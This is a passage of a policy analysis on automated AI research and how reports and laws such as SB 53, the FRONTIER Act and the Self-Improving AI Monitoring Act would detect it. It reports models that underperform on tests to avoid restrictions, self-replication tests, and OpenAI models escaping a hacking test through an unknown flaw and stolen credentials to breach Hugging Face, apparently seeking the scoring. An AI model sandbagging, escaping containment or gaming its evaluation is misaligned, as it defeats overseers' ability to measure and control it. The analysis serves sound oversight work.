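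These findings covered science in general. The update did not separately assess how much AI was speeding up AI research, where progress could be faster because most experiments run on computers and a program can often score the results.

The evidence on programming was more relevant, but mixed. In experiments at large companies, developers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained most. But in a controlled study of 16 experienced developers, those using AI took 19% longer. They were working on large codebases they already knew well, so explaining a task to the AI may have taken longer than doing it. Engineers at frontier developers are often in the same position, so the study is relevant to them despite its small size. However, it tested tools from early 2025, and the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate had risen from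 18 minutes to over two hours within a year.

The update did not discuss the dates that companies had given for automated AI research or AGI. Four months earlier, Jack Clark had told Congress to expect "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI announced its targets for automated research in the same month that the update was published. The update contained useful evidence for legislators who wanted to know whether other experts agreed with Clark, but it did not assess his forecast.

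The updates shortened the delay between a discovery and an official summary of it. But they relied on published research, and there was still very little of that on how AI was changing the work inside AI companies.

### What the 2026 edition found

The second full edition contains the series' most detailed treatment of automated AI research. Bengio and colleagues concluded in a heading that it "is unclear how much AI-assisted research automation will accelerate AI R&D". They also added numbers from a pilot study, in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speedup. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of predicting events.

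Bengio and colleagues report that the estimate rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. This must be the superforecasters' figure, because the AI experts' estimate was already 20%.

The 18% figure means the superforecasters thought a threefold speedup probably would not follow even if AI could do a month of research better than people. Much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is therefore about what happens after AI becomes good at research. Even if Clark's forecast for 2028 comes true, progress might speed up much less than Aschenbrenner expected.

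Bengio and colleagues gave reasons why automation might not speed up AI research much. Researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, which the usual tests leave out, and finding out whether a new training method works takes a long time. Large experiments would still be slow even if AI ran them. But if each advance made the next one easier, "decades of progress could happen in years". An 8% chance of even a threefold speedup is large enough for a government to prepare for.

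The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, contributed four scenarios for 2030. In the slowest, progress stalls and AI still needs people to prompt it and check its work on tasks that would take a person hours. In the next, AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, it completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month, while people still provide high-level direction. In the fastest, AI matches or exceeds people at cognitive work, partly because it increasingly contributes to its own development. The OECD considered all four plausible and did not say which was most likely.

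#### Does "experts disagree" hide too much?

The 2026 writing group included Tom Davidson of Forethought, which expects full automation of AI research to bring much faster progress. It also included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. He and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the report, have argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy. A government that accepted Davidson's view would act very differently from one that accepted Kapoor's, but the finished report summarises such differences as "experts disagree".

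A summary of every contributor's opinions would be unreadable, and agreement on the evidence is useful even if the writers draw different conclusions from it. The forecasts and scenarios were meant to be more specific than "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", a prediction that could hardly turn out wrong. But the text does not explain why the experts in AI forecasting gave more than twice the superforecasters' estimate. Legislators would have learned more if it had identified the assumption that divided the two groups, such as how much computing power limits research.

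Measurements of progress are uncertain, however. According to one estimate in the 2026 edition, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three a year, close to the rate Aschenbrenner used, but the data were consistent with any factor from two to six. A 36-fold improvement takes just over five years at twofold a year and two years at sixfold. AI could therefore speed up this kind of progress considerably before anyone outside the companies could be sure of it.

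Bengio and colleagues also linked automated research to the risk of losing control of AI. They named AI research, alongside critical infrastructure, as a sensitive area in which to deploy AI, and expected competition to influence when companies did so. They thought current systems lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control. But some models could now tell when they were being tested, and in experiments some scored lower on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Tests could therefore underestimate how well AI can do AI research.

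### What the 2026 edition missed

The 2026 edition drew on evidence published before December 2025, and parts of it were soon out of date. It reported that the best systems could complete software tasks about two and a half hours long with a 50% success rate, and that this length was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, reaching 12 hours would have taken about 16 months, but METR's measurements reached that level in early 2026, in less than a year.

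The experts had also been too cautious about mathematics. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, they gave even odds that by 2030 AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult test. Within ten months of the report's publication, AI had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Bengio had also underestimated AI a year earlier, when o3 surprised him. Both cases suggest that official estimates of AI progress have tended to be too low, at least where a computer or an expert can check the answer.

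The case is less clear for everyday work. Bengio and colleagues wrote that reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible". By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing more workdays than its human researchers, but people still often stepped in on the longer tasks. Whether that counts as reliable automation depends on how much human help the definition allows.

The 2026 edition's main experimental evidence on AI research itself was again that agents outperform people when both have two hours but do worse when both have eight. The description matches Wijk's experiment, which used agents released in 2024. If it is the same experiment, the evidence governments received in February 2026 was about models more than a year old, in a field that changes greatly in a year.

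The most detailed figures from inside Anthropic and OpenAI came out only between June and the autumn of 2026, too late for even a faster report to include. The experts could have discussed OpenAI's targets for an automated researcher, which were public before the cut-off, but the passage on research automation does not mention them.

### Britain's own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models itself, so it does not have to wait for others to publish. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had evaluated more than 30 leading models since November 2023, but had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. In December 2025 it published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report aimed to "cut through hype and misinformation", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* factsheet (2025).

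The factsheet lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people as areas of testing. Autonomous behaviour is the closest of these to automated AI research. For example, AISI has tested whether models could carry out the steps needed to copy themselves onto other computers without permission. Bengio and colleagues reproduced the results for two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, and their results on the other tasks varied more. Models still could not reliably get past the identity checks that protect access to cloud computing.

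Copying an AI system is much easier than improving one, and a perfect copy would only have the same abilities as the original. The two are still connected, because a system that had escaped its developer's control would need computing power before it could do its own research. But a company can automate all of its research with models that never leave its data centres, and a replication test would not detect this.

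AISI or its American counterpart, CAISI, could learn more by repeating Wijk's comparison on each new model. If agents began to benefit as much as people do from having eight hours to work, that would be an early sign that they were becoming able to do whole research projects.

### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second international body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, serve for three years and are to report every year. The panel has a wider brief than the Safety Report, which narrowed its second edition to risks at the frontier of AI partly so that the two would complement each other.

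According to the United Nations (2026), the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released on 1 July, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. If that is right, faster AI research would leave safeguards further behind unless AI sped up safety work just as much. The warning is a good reason to find out how fast research is moving, but it is not evidence that AI has sped it up.

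The journalist Maria Ressa and Bengio co-chair the panel and appeared together at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Bengio was also among the sources the European Commission gave for von der Leyen's forecast. If the Commission, the Safety Report and the UN panel all expect rapid progress, their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem to a government, because Bengio had a part in each. Many other experts worked on the Safety Report and the UN panel's report, however, so neither is simply his personal view. The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

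## Laws that reach AI used inside the companies

Official experts and testing institutes mostly see what companies choose to share. A law can require disclosure, but most rules for frontier AI take effect when a company releases a model, and automated research happens before that. A company could have its newest model write code and run experiments for months, then use the results to train a successor, before it had to tell the public about any of this.

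*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) pointed out that the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before external release. The institutes had no way to track the models companies were using in their own research. In September 2025, California enacted a law covering part of this gap, and members of Congress proposed federal rules in 2026.

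### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Its most relevant duties apply to companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but not while only its own staff use the model.

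Two other duties do apply to internal use. Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it handles the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

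The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. These dangers do not include automated research, so a company whose AI did 90% of its research would not have to report that figure. It would have to mention the research only if it was relevant to its assessment of one of the listed dangers.

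A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. It could not ignore internal use, because its framework must cover it and breaking the framework violates the law. But the company writes the framework, so it has considerable freedom to decide how often and how thoroughly to assess internal use.

The summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. SB 53 expressly lets the state share safety incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it has no such provision for the summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised report every year from January 2027, but only on incidents. California's emergency officials could therefore receive a warning about automated research that legislators never see.

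The final amendments weakened the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. TechNet, a technology trade group, was among the organisations that had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers the share is far smaller. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry these companies more.

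SB 53 also adds whistleblower protections, but only for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that AI had taken over most of the company's research might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also deals with catastrophic risk from frontier models. A 2025 State Senate version of the bill required large developers to have a written safety and security protocol in place "before deploying a frontier model". If deploying means giving outsiders access, as it does in California, this requirement would not apply while a developer used a model only internally.

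*California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a guide to SB 53 by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the EU AI Act requires developers to disclose information to regulators, while California requires them to publish it. Developers may answer regulators more frankly in private because competitors cannot read the answers, but independent researchers cannot check them either. If developers have to disclose only once they release a model, both approaches reveal automated research too late.

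### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Much of it resembles SB 53. Large developers would have to publish a framework that covers internal use, and CAISI would set up a confidential channel for reports on catastrophic risk from models that companies use internally. Filing these reports would be voluntary, although California had made a similar report compulsory.

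The draft goes further than California on outside checks. Every six months, a large developer would have to let a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation, examine its safety practices. The auditor could ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report to CAISI's director. If a model's new abilities made an earlier finding invalid, the auditor would have seven days to say so. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of $1 million a day for each violation.

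Auditors would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed it. This test is sensible for many products but could be very permissive here, because a developer that expects automated research to cure diseases and transform the economy could use those benefits to justify a great deal of risk. Both the risks and the benefits would also be forecasts.

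CAISI would receive $100 million a year for three years, more than the $84 million IFP had recommended. Its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and would track American and foreign progress towards "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence". The draft does not name any milestones, but automated AI research could be one.

In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still enforce general laws and rules on what happens once a model is deployed. It is uncertain whether California could still enforce its rules on internal use. The part of the draft on state laws defines deploying a model as making it "available for use", without requiring that the user be a third party. A company could argue that a model used only by its own researchers was still in development, so California could not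 regulate it. California could reply that the company had deployed the model as soon as its researchers started using it.

The ban on state rules would take effect at once, but companies would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. For much of that year, a developer might have no duty under California or federal law to publish a framework covering its internal models. The audit rules would expire three years after the law passed, so they would operate for only about two years unless Congress renewed them.

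The draft drew opposing criticisms. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called overriding state law a "non-starter".

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) described as part of the same framework. It would close the largest gap in the draft. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risk from their models, including risk from internal use.

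| | SB 53 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, both over three years |
| Reports on internal-use risk | Summaries of any assessments, normally every three months | Confidential channel, but no stated duty to report | Compulsory |
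| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Outside audits | Not compulsory | Every six months | Every year, with ongoing assessment of the very largest developers |
| Usual maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, but the secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. Companies could challenge an order in court, and breaking one could cost them $10 million per violation per day. No other measure here includes a power to stop automated research already under way inside a company. But the secretary could use this power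 only after learning of the danger, so it depends heavily on the reports and on the auditors, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is weaker than the draft on one point. It still requires a framework to cover the decision to use a model internally, but omits the draft's separate requirement to cover managing the risks of that use. The bill is also meant to replace SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, though it would leave states more freedom than the draft, which would ban all state rules specifically about AI development.

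The federal proposals define safety incidents more broadly than California does. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the incident must involve harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a loss of control counts even if it causes no death or injury, which matters because AI agents can do serious things without injuring anyone.

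In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the act's sponsors, then sought to add language on containing AI systems and wanted a committee to work on the bill in September. LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, *US HB9925*, listed it that month as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

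### Six months of automated research

Suppose a large Californian developer finishes training a model in January and keeps it secret. The model does most of the company's research until the end of June, and nothing goes badly wrong.

Under SB 53, the company would already have published a framework describing how it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company, but it would not have to announce that it had started. If it assessed the catastrophic risk and followed the usual schedule, it would send the Office of Emergency Services a summary around the end of March and another around the end of June. Each summary might give only the company's view that the risk was low and its reasons.

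If the company released the model in July, it would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, but it would not have to say that the model had been doing the company's research. If the company never released the model and used it only to build a better one, the public would get no transparency report on it.

If "deployment" in the 2025 version of the RAISE Act meant release, the company would need its safety protocol in place by July. It would make any disclosures required by the EU AI Act to regulators, who would learn about the model before July only if the disclosure duty applied to unreleased models.

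Once its audits had begun, the federal draft would give outsiders a much better chance of finding out that AI was doing most of a company's research. An auditor with access to staff and systems would probably notice within those six months and could tell CAISI. The FRONTIER Act would also require the company to report, and would give its auditor access at any time if the company was in the top tier, which covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

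Even then, nobody would have to find out how much faster the research had become, how many experiments AI had chosen without human input, or how far ahead the secret model was of those on sale. Legislators would need these facts to judge the developers' forecasts. An auditor might collect some of them while assessing catastrophic risk, but measuring automated research is the aim of a separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act.

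### What researchers have proposed

In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues saw that this left the meaning of approval unclear, because a manager could approve an AI-planned training run without understanding what it would do. They held a two-day workshop with 20 participants to work out minimum safeguards. Their team included researchers from Chinese universities and laboratories as well as Western organisations.

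They proposed two thresholds. A company reaches the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its research productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. They argued that by then, its staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models, even if AI does most of the work. The company should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

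Some companies may already have crossed this threshold. If output rises in proportion to the number of staff, any gain of more than twofold from AI is enough, because losing the AI would then cut output by more than half. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain, so the true gain could be well below their estimate and still exceed twofold.

The second threshold is much further off, and AI may never reach it. It requires agents that can quickly, perhaps within a year, improve AI to the point where it could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The agents would have to do this with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power used to train a leading model. Clymer and colleagues wanted developers, before that point, to protect their software against theft by people or AI systems, and to tell their home governments rapidly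 about any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research.

SB 53 only partly meets that last recommendation. Its summaries would go to a state office rather than the national government, and a summary every three months could arrive too late if AI can develop dangerous abilities within months. Clymer and colleagues suggested that governments could continuously test the models companies use internally, interview technical staff and acquire new powers to intervene quickly. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders resemble those powers. The researchers thought most safety practices would take more than two years to prepare, so a government that waited for proof that the second threshold had been crossed would probably start too late.

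### Trade secrets, security and cost

A company's research methods may be its most valuable secret, and a detailed account of how it automates research could help competitors. Confidential reporting addresses much of this concern, and disclosing the share of experiments that AI runs without help reveals far less than describing the experiments. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that developers may also redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets. They must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. Outsiders may still learn little, as happened when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

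Confidentiality also creates a security problem, because an office that holds reports on the most dangerous unreleased models is an attractive target for spies. SB 53 requires the state to restrict access, but an emergency management office is probably easier to penetrate than an intelligence agency. The draft's auditors could reduce this risk if they examined the most sensitive material inside the company, under its security rules, and sent the government only their findings. They would need to be independent enough to report problems at a company that pays them, and the draft would require them to show their independence from the AI industry to get a licence.

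The burden of reporting is a weak objection to SB 53 itself, because the law requires only summaries of companies' existing assessments and exempts start-ups below the revenue threshold. Clymer and colleagues suggested tracking measures such as how much code AI writes. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably produce these easily, given the figures they have already published.

Cost is a stronger argument if many states pass different laws, since a developer would then have to comply with each of them. Obernolte and his colleagues used this argument to support a single national standard. A national standard would also give the information to federal officials, who can act on national security. But the June draft could have replaced California's compulsory reports on internal use with voluntary ones, so companies would have saved money partly by telling the government less. The FRONTIER Act avoids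 this by making the federal reports compulsory too.

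## The employees' request of July 2026 and the bills to measure self-improving AI

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for automated AI research. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) they wrote that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They thought the resulting speedup in progress was hard to predict, but saw "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Competition also put every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone.

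The employees' one request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" required "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means managing the speed of that development across all the leading companies, which may or may not mean slowing it.

The employees did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and they did not propose a law, a date or a level of automation at which pacing should begin. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said "they don't want a pause". Some coverage did not make this clear. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that top staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

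The statement came about a week after news of the Hugging Face break-in. Two OpenAI models, the new GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, had escaped from a closed hacking test. They reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. Nolan reported that the models were after the answers to the test, though METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be finding out how OpenAI scored it. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

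### Who signed

Several signatories help decide what their companies build. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed along with four of his co-founders. Other signatories include Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

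A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Almost half worked at Anthropic. By one count from the first day, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz reproduced these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and noted that Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who do no research, so the percentages are weak evidence of opinion among researchers.

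OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reported.

The statement was therefore partly company policy, and less of a staff revolt than the headlines suggested. It is good evidence of what the companies were willing to have the government prepare for, but weaker evidence that automated research was close, because many signatories had a stake in companies that benefit from that belief. The signatories were, though, asking for tools that could one day hold their own companies back.

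### What the signatories disagreed about

People with different views could sign the request because it was so general. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought the world had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

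Companies that try this without a government may run into antitrust law, because competitors who agree to produce less or release later can look like a cartel. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised the antitrust problem when he signed. A government could permit the companies to coordinate and check that each one complied. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

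His colleague Jason Wolfe suggested starting at home, with more transparency about how companies train their most advanced models, how they use them internally and how fast they are progressing. "Democratic decisions are impossible", he wrote, if the public and policymakers lack that information. This is a much smaller task than an international agreement, and Congress could take it on without China's cooperation. Any later agreement would also need it, because managing the speed of AI progress requires a way to measure it.

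Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He objected that the "emerging risks" they wanted time to address could mean either models hacking other companies, as had just happened, or future AI wiping out humanity. He argued that security measures and oversight might help with today's models but would be futile against machines that were rapidly improving themselves. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it because it let people with very different fears sign.

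The ambiguity also let politicians read their own preferences into the statement. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed it on 4 August and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The employees had not asked for mandatory rules. Even people who wanted action soon could disagree about what it should be. IFP thought some preparation was justified despite the uncertainty, because the possible dangers were serious and there was a risk of political backlash.

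### Letters from Congress in May and June

Some members of Congress had raised automated AI research before the employees did. In mid-May, 35 House members from both parties, led by Ohio Republican Bob Latta, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They wanted federal agencies and industry to plan together for AI systems with powerful hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and to give defenders controlled access to these systems under a voluntary framework, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026).

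In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta, the members also warned that as general-purpose models improved, they might acquire new capabilities in hacking, in research relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and in "AI research and development (R&D) itself". The letter was about cybersecurity, and the members mentioned automated AI research only briefly. But they listed it with the dangers that government testers already looked for, which the administration's AI Action Plan had not done.

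Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the Trump administration in June, urging it to evaluate autonomous AI systems, including ones that can improve themselves. He favoured voluntary federal testing and proposed no specific rules or numerical thresholds, according to Leodex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*.

Both letters depended on federal officials being able to do the testing, but CAISI's position was uncertain. In another letter that June, the Office of Sen. Budd (2026) praised CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for American AI developers and cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in CAISI.

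### What the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would do

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote the first of these measures to focus on automated AI research. Harrigan's office announced it on 31 August in *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026). Whitesides said that Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast people were handing AI development over to machines.

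In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an announcement from Rep. George Whitesides' office, the sponsors presented the bill as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*. A date of 9 July in the bill's file suggests that drafting may have begun before the employees published their request. The bill answers only part of that request. The employees wanted international tools for pacing AI development, while Whitesides and Harrigan proposed measuring it in the United States.

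The four-page *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would amend the law that governs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. The bill gives every duty to NIST's director and does not mention CAISI, though its sponsors expect CAISI to do the work.

#### Tracking trends

The director would have to assess trends in what AI systems can do, including their ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct" AI research. The assessment would use companies' disclosures under the bill and other information. This would make the director responsible for tracking automated AI research over time, a job the Action Plan had not assigned to anyone.

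But the bill sets no schedule for the assessments and does not require the director to publish them or send them to Congress. A member of Congress who wanted to compare a company's forecast with the government's figures would still have to request the figures and might not get them.

#### Asking companies for their figures

CAISI tests models before release under voluntary memorandums of understanding with developers. The bill would bar the director from signing one with a frontier developer unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped build the model being evaluated.

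The director could request any relevant measure that the company already kept in the ordinary course of business, such as OpenAI's count of agent workdays for each human workday or the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude. These requests would add little work because companies would already have the figures. However, a company could stop keeping a measure that had become embarrassing.

The director could also ask for an estimate of how much of the AI's work on the new model humans had not reviewed, and for the method used to make it. This estimate would bear more directly on the disputed question of whether AI is helping researchers or replacing them. AI might write 90% of the code at each of two companies, but if engineers check all of it at one and almost none at the other, the second has gone much further towards automating research.

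The bill does not define human review. An engineer who reads every line of code has reviewed it, but a manager who approves a one-page summary of a hundred experiments might also claim to have reviewed them. Two companies that work the same way could report very different figures, so the director would need to see their methods.

These items are only examples, because the bill covers any information about how AI was used to build the model. The director could also ask how many experiments AI had chosen or how much computing power it had used on them. No House member asked for such figures at the 2025 hearings.

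#### Testing for research ability

Each evaluation would also have to test whether the model could do AI research autonomously. The Biden administration had ordered a narrower test in 2024, covering only models that could automate the development of other dangerous models. Whitesides and Harrigan would require the broader test in every new agreement with a frontier developer.

The bills left the choice of test to the director. CAISI could ask a model to improve a smaller one, as in PostTrainBench, or compare the model with human engineers who have eight hours for the same task. If CAISI used the same test on every company's models, Congress would get a comparison that company reports cannot provide. Changing the test each time would make a trend much harder to see.

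### Is a voluntary agreement enough?

The approach has advantages. CAISI already works with the leading developers, so measurement could start without a new agency or years of rule-making. Developers have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and any that had endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* would look inconsistent if they refused to share a few figures. Republicans who dislike regulation can support the bill more easily because it doesn't ban anything companies do.

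But any company could avoid the disclosures by not signing an agreement, and the bill includes no penalties. Because the bill would stop the director from making agreements without the new terms, a company that rejected them would also avoid the tests CAISI runs now, and the government could end up knowing less about it than before. This seems unlikely while companies want the government's goodwill, but a developer with something to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse to sign.

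The bill also depends on companies submitting models for testing before release. Whitesides's office argued for the bill by citing the Hugging Face break-in, which it said "no federal agency had advance visibility into". But according to OpenAI, the more capable of the two models was an internal prototype that it never intended to release, so testing before release would probably never have covered it.

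The disclosures would work better on secret models that help to build public ones. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to do most of its research for six months, then submits the successor to CAISI. The director could ask how much AI had contributed to building the successor, and the government would learn, though late, what the secret model had been doing.

The director of NIST may ask for figures but does not have to, and also decides which systems count as frontier models. An administration that doubted the forecasts could therefore obey the law while asking for very little.

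A lack of money would also limit the work. Congress had most recently set aside $10 million for CAISI, and the bill adds no funding. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, thought CAISI probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The Monitoring Act would probably improve what the government knows about companies that cooperate. That information is worth having because these companies now include several of the leading developers. To learn about the others, Congress would have to make disclosure compulsory. It could add the Monitoring Act's questions to the FRONTIER Act, which already requires reports and outside audits.

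### Bills that would compel developers

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2024 Senate hearing with former insiders, wanted compulsory evaluations. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September 2026 they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that they cited recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites.

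Hawley and Blumenthal's approach removes the main weakness of the Monitoring Act, because a developer could not avoid scrutiny by declining an agreement. But compulsory tests would reveal little about automated research if they covered only hacking and weapons. The Monitoring Act includes more useful questions on that subject, but it provides less power to get answers.

Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked Clark about automated AI R&D in 2025, worked on a different kind of safeguard with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. They wanted AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut a system down. This could limit the damage from an out-of-control AI, but only if somebody noticed the problem in time. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own models until days after the victim had contained it. A kill switch also would not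 help legislators find out how much research AI was doing.

#### The objection of 29 September

On 29 September, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas blocked a different AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects.

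It could be confused with the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, whose last recorded action was on 29 September 2025, according to a June 2026 listing by Legisletter. Hawley also argued for compulsory testing before release in The Washington Post on the day Cruz objected.

Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. These details come from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

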